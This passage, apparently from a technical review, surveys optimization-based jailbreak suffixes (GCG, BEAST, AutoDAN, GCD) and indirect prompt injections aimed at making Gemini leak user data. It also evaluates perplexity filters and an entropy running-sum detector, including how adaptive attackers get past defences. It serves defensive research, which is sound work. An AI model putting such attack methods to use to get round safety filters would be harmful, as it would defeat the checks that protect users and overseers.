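GCD's better candidates probably eased the trade-off between plausibility and effect on the Llama models, where its success rate, perplexity and StrongREJECT score were all good. How much they helped is unknown, because Turbal and colleagues didn't test next-word or gradient candidates in place of the gap-filling ones while keeping everything else the same. Inpainting also uses a diffusion model but had much less success on both Llama models, which suggests that the exact check matters at least as much as the candidates. Part of GCD's improvement may also have come at the expense of the prompt's meaning, which Turbal and colleagues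 didn't measure directly.

Earlier work on classifiers shows how much less often attacks can succeed when they must preserve meaning and grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether two attacks that swap words for synonyms had preserved the meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70 out of 5, where 4 means "agree". One attack turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened the first attack's rules until people agreed the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

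A search can also require from the start that the meaning stay the same. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, look for rewordings of a question that make a model contradict or ignore a document it has been given. The original and the rewording must each imply the other, as judged by a language model. "She bought oranges" and "She bought fruit" would fail, because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first. This check is too slow to run on thousands of candidates, so their version of GCG leaves it until the end. Before that, it takes candidates from BERT, discards those that move the sentence's embedding too far, and uses the gradient only to rank the rest. Across all the search methods they tried, rewordings reduced models' faithfulness to the document by up to 50% (for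 GPT-5-mini), so a search that must preserve meaning can still find effective attacks.

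## Detecting adversarial text that reads fluently

GCG and random search produce text with very improbable tokens, which a perplexity filter can catch. BEAST and AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) mostly avoid such tokens, but they pick dozens of tokens in a row for their effect, which may leave a pattern even when no single token looks odd. Detecting that pattern probably requires a test that adds up weak evidence over many tokens.

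### Perplexity filters

The simplest filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested this in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, soon after GCG came out. They made 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, except those that still ended in the row of exclamation marks that the search starts with.

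A filter can also split the prompt into windows and block it if any window is above the threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the whole-prompt and window filters on GCG suffixes with five chat models. They set each threshold at the highest value among plain AdvBench requests and used windows of ten tokens. The whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of the GCG prompts, and the window filter missed none.

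Jain and colleagues then added a fluency penalty to GCG. With a moderate penalty, nearly all the texts passed the whole-prompt filter but only 20% passed the window filter, and the attack succeeded about as rarely as the plain request. They asked whether this weakness of text search would last. That same year, AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) overcame it, at least against whole-prompt filters.

The filters also block ordinary prompts. On a set of normal instructions, Jain and colleagues measured average false alarm rates of 6% for the whole-prompt filter and 9% for the windowed filter. With Vicuna as the scoring model, the rates were 11% and 15%. The windowed filter can raise more false alarms because one unusual stretch is enough to trigger it. If each window of an ordinary prompt had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt with 20 independent windows would have a 9.5% chance of being blocked.

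Plenty of legitimate text is hard for any model to predict, such as the identifier in a link or the numbers in an equation. Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some scored ten times as high as the adversarial prompts. The highest scores came from single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematics, other languages, spelling mistakes or unusual symbols.

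A single typo can push a short text over a perplexity filter's threshold. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found for GPT-2 was about 1,000, so a filter using it would block the sentence for the typo alone. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.

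Thresholds also don't carry over from one scoring model to another. The bigram limit in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* avoids this problem.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a classifier on the perplexity and length of each prompt. GCG prompts are fairly long because they consist of a request and a suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexities are very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreak prompts, because those read like ordinary text.

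### A filter on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a perplexity filter against both readable and unreadable attacks. In an indirect prompt injection, the adversarial text is in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. The attacks in this study tried to make Gemini send the user's private data to someone else.

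One of the attacks, called Beam Search, starts with a plain written instruction, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps them if they make the unwanted action more probable. Like BEAST, it develops several texts at once and drops the ones with low scores. Unlike BEAST, it doesn't draw its tokens from the model's predictions, so it doesn't favor likely tokens and the added text is gibberish. A perplexity filter would therefore score its text much more like text from GCG or random search than text from BEAST.

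The filter caught 75% of the beam-search texts for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary emails. It caught none of the texts from TAP and Actor-Critic, two attacks in which language models write the instructions. A 20-token window worked best of the sizes compared, catching 81% of the beam-search texts with no false alarms and 90% with a 1% false-alarm rate. The samples were probably small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16.

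Judged by the texts it catches, the filter works extremely well against beam search, as Shi and colleagues conclude, but an attacker needs only one text that gets through. On Gemini 2.0, they reported that the best text from beam search succeeded 98.6% of the time without the filter and 97.8% with it. The filter checks only the email or calendar entry, which stays the same in every test conversation, so a text that passes once passes every time. When they ran the search itself with the filter in place, the best text succeeded only 68% of the time, perhaps because the filter made it harder for the search to tell which changes helped.

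Unreadable text also seems easier to train against. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks, and Shi and colleagues then ran new searches against it in two scenarios. The success rate of beam search, which produces unreadable text, fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in one scenario and from 98.6% to zero in the other. The success rate of TAP, which produces readable text, fell from 99.8% to 53.6% and from 100% to 94.6%.

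### A running sum of uncertainty

None of these results covers text like BEAST's, which is neither gibberish nor quite natural. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* examines single tokens instead of windows, using context to help decide which tokens are suspicious. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a small but lasting change in entropy. They presented their detector, CPD Online, at ICML 2026.

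The detector uses the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × ln p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, if it splits its probability equally among four tokens. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it reads the next token, whereas perplexity depends on which token comes next. A fluent suffix can raise the entropy without containing any very improbable token, partly because uncertain positions give a search more plausible tokens to choose from. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* also uses entropy, but measures it in the first ten tokens of the model's reply.

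What counts as high entropy depends on the model, so the detector needs a baseline. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before every user's message. Let μ be the median entropy over the system prompt, and let σ be 1.4826 times the median distance from μ. (The factor makes σ equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve.) The detector then processes the user's message one token at a time:

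Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0

The method raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. This is E. S. Page's 1954 method, a standard way to detect a change in a series of measurements. It subtracts a constant allowance k at every step, and k is 0 in the main experiments.

Suppose μ is 2.0 nats, σ is 1.0 and h is 4, and a message has these invented entropies:

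| Token | Entropy | Z | W with k = 0 | W with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

With k = 0, the alarm comes at token 9. Token 2 has the highest entropy, but the two predictable tokens after it bring the sum back to zero. Tokens 5 to 9 are each slightly above the baseline, and together they push the sum past the threshold. The sum was last at zero at token 4, so the detector estimates that the suffix starts at token 5. With k = 0.5, the sum grows more slowly and there is no alarm yet.

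A window can also detect a raised average, but that average doesn't grow when the rise lasts longer. Forty tokens with a Z of 0.5 average 0.5, but their running sum reaches 20. Because the sum keeps growing, an ordinary message will also set off the alarm if its entropy stays slightly above the system prompt's for long enough.

### The test with matched perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a test in which whole-prompt perplexity would be useless. Each of its 1,012 adversarial prompts is a harmful request followed by a suffix. GCG, Zhu et al.'s AutoDAN and a version of Liu et al.'s AutoDAN supplied 200 suffixes each, BEAST supplied 100, and AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write suffixes, supplied 312. They chose 1,012 ordinary prompts from a set of questions in many languages and a set of varied instructions, matching their perplexities to those of the prompts from Zhu et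 al.'s AutoDAN, BEAST and AdvPrompter.

The table compares the detector with the best of five window sizes for each model. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of adversarial prompts the detector catches. AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | F1, best window | F1, running sum | AUROC, best window | AUROC, running sum |
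|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. This follows from how Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show that perplexity filters are useless on real traffic.

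A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of 0.67 on this balanced set, so the F1 scores make the detectors look better than they are. The running sum is clearly better than windows on the two LLaMA models. On the other models its lead is small or absent, and its F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.11 across the five parts of the data used for testing.

Of the prompts that the running sum flagged on LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% triggered it inside an adversarial suffix and 20.4% were ordinary prompts. None triggered it in the request before the suffix. For windows, only 17% to 46% of alarms fell entirely within the suffix, and many of the rest came from windows that straddled its start. Together with the F1 score, the 79.6% implies that the running sum caught about 84% of the adversarial prompts and flagged about 22% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if 4% of a system's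 prompts were attacks, only about one alarm in seven would be real. The false alarm rate on typical traffic could be lower, though, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately chose difficult ordinary prompts.

The running sum accounts for more of the improvement than entropy does. On LLaMA-2-7B, they also tried the surprisal of each token, which is the quantity that perplexity averages. These are the F1 scores:

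| | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Surprisal did better than entropy with both methods. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still use entropy in the rest of the paper because they can take its baseline from the system prompt.

### Whether the detector partly measures length

The two sets of prompts match in perplexity, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues didn't match them in length. Half of the ordinary prompts are questions, which tend to be short, while every adversarial prompt has a suffix after the request. A running sum can grow larger over a longer text, so some of the detector's success may come from length alone. Length was already a useful clue in Alon and Kamfonas's classifier.

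Two other results fit this explanation. Setting k to −0.5 raised the F1 score on all six models, most of all on Vicuna-7B, where it went from 0.77 to 0.85. This setting adds half a point at every token, so W tends to rise even in text with average entropy, and the score partly measures length. With k = 0.5, which penalizes long texts, the detector did worse than the best window on both Vicuna models.

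The other result comes from a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B with ordinary prompts of higher perplexity. When the ordinary prompts had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90, while that of a 15-token window fell from 0.81 to 0.67. At its best threshold, the window flagged 99% of the ordinary prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute the detector's improvement to ordinary prompts keeping a steady entropy even when their perplexity is high. But ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are also often short, which would have the same effect. Scoring each prompt by its number of tokens would be an easy way to measure how much length contributes.

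### Results for each attack

In the appendix's graphs for LLaMA-2-7B, the running sum climbs quickly after the start of a GCG suffix. It climbs more gradually for AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) and AdvPrompter, and varies more from one prompt to the next. This is consistent with GCG leaving a few strong signals and fluent methods leaving many weak ones. The appendix also plots detection with GCG alone and with GCG left out, but gives no table of detection rates for each attack.

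A harder test leaves one attack out when setting the threshold, then runs the detector on that attack. Averaged over five attacks and six models, the F1 score was 0.47 for the running sum and 0.48 for the best window, so the running sum's advantage disappeared. AUROC scores were also similar. The comparison favours windows somewhat, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the best window size separately for each model and attack.

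Both scores are much lower than in the main test, mostly because each attack supplies only 100 to 312 prompts against 1,012 ordinary ones, so false alarms lower F1 more. With 200 attack prompts, a detector that caught 84% of them and flagged 22% of the ordinary prompts would have an F1 score of about 0.57.

### Using the detector as a first check

A detector with this many false alarms is more useful for deciding which prompts need a closer look than for blocking them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried running it before LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and takes about half a second per prompt. The detector adds almost no computation because the chat model calculates the necessary probabilities anyway.

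The evaluation used a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were adversarial. Sending only suspicious prompts to the first version of LLaMA Guard avoided 42% of the calls, compared with 18% for the best window. The F1 score was 0.82, against 0.81 when LLaMA Guard checked every prompt. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, which means about 20 more missed attacks, while the share of alarms that were correct rose from 77% to 81%. With the second version of LLaMA Guard, the detector avoided 34% of the calls at the same F1 score as checking every prompt.

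The tests cover only suffixes that follow a user's request, so they don't show how well the detector would work on injected emails or on prompts that a method like GCD generates in full. The detector also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which outside developers often can't get.

No one has tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. Some of the GCG suffixes in the benchmark were also optimized to get past LLaMA Guard, but none were optimized to get past this detector. The reported scores may therefore overstate how well the detector works against attackers who know about it. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 against three attacks each. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks found by searching with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks found without it.
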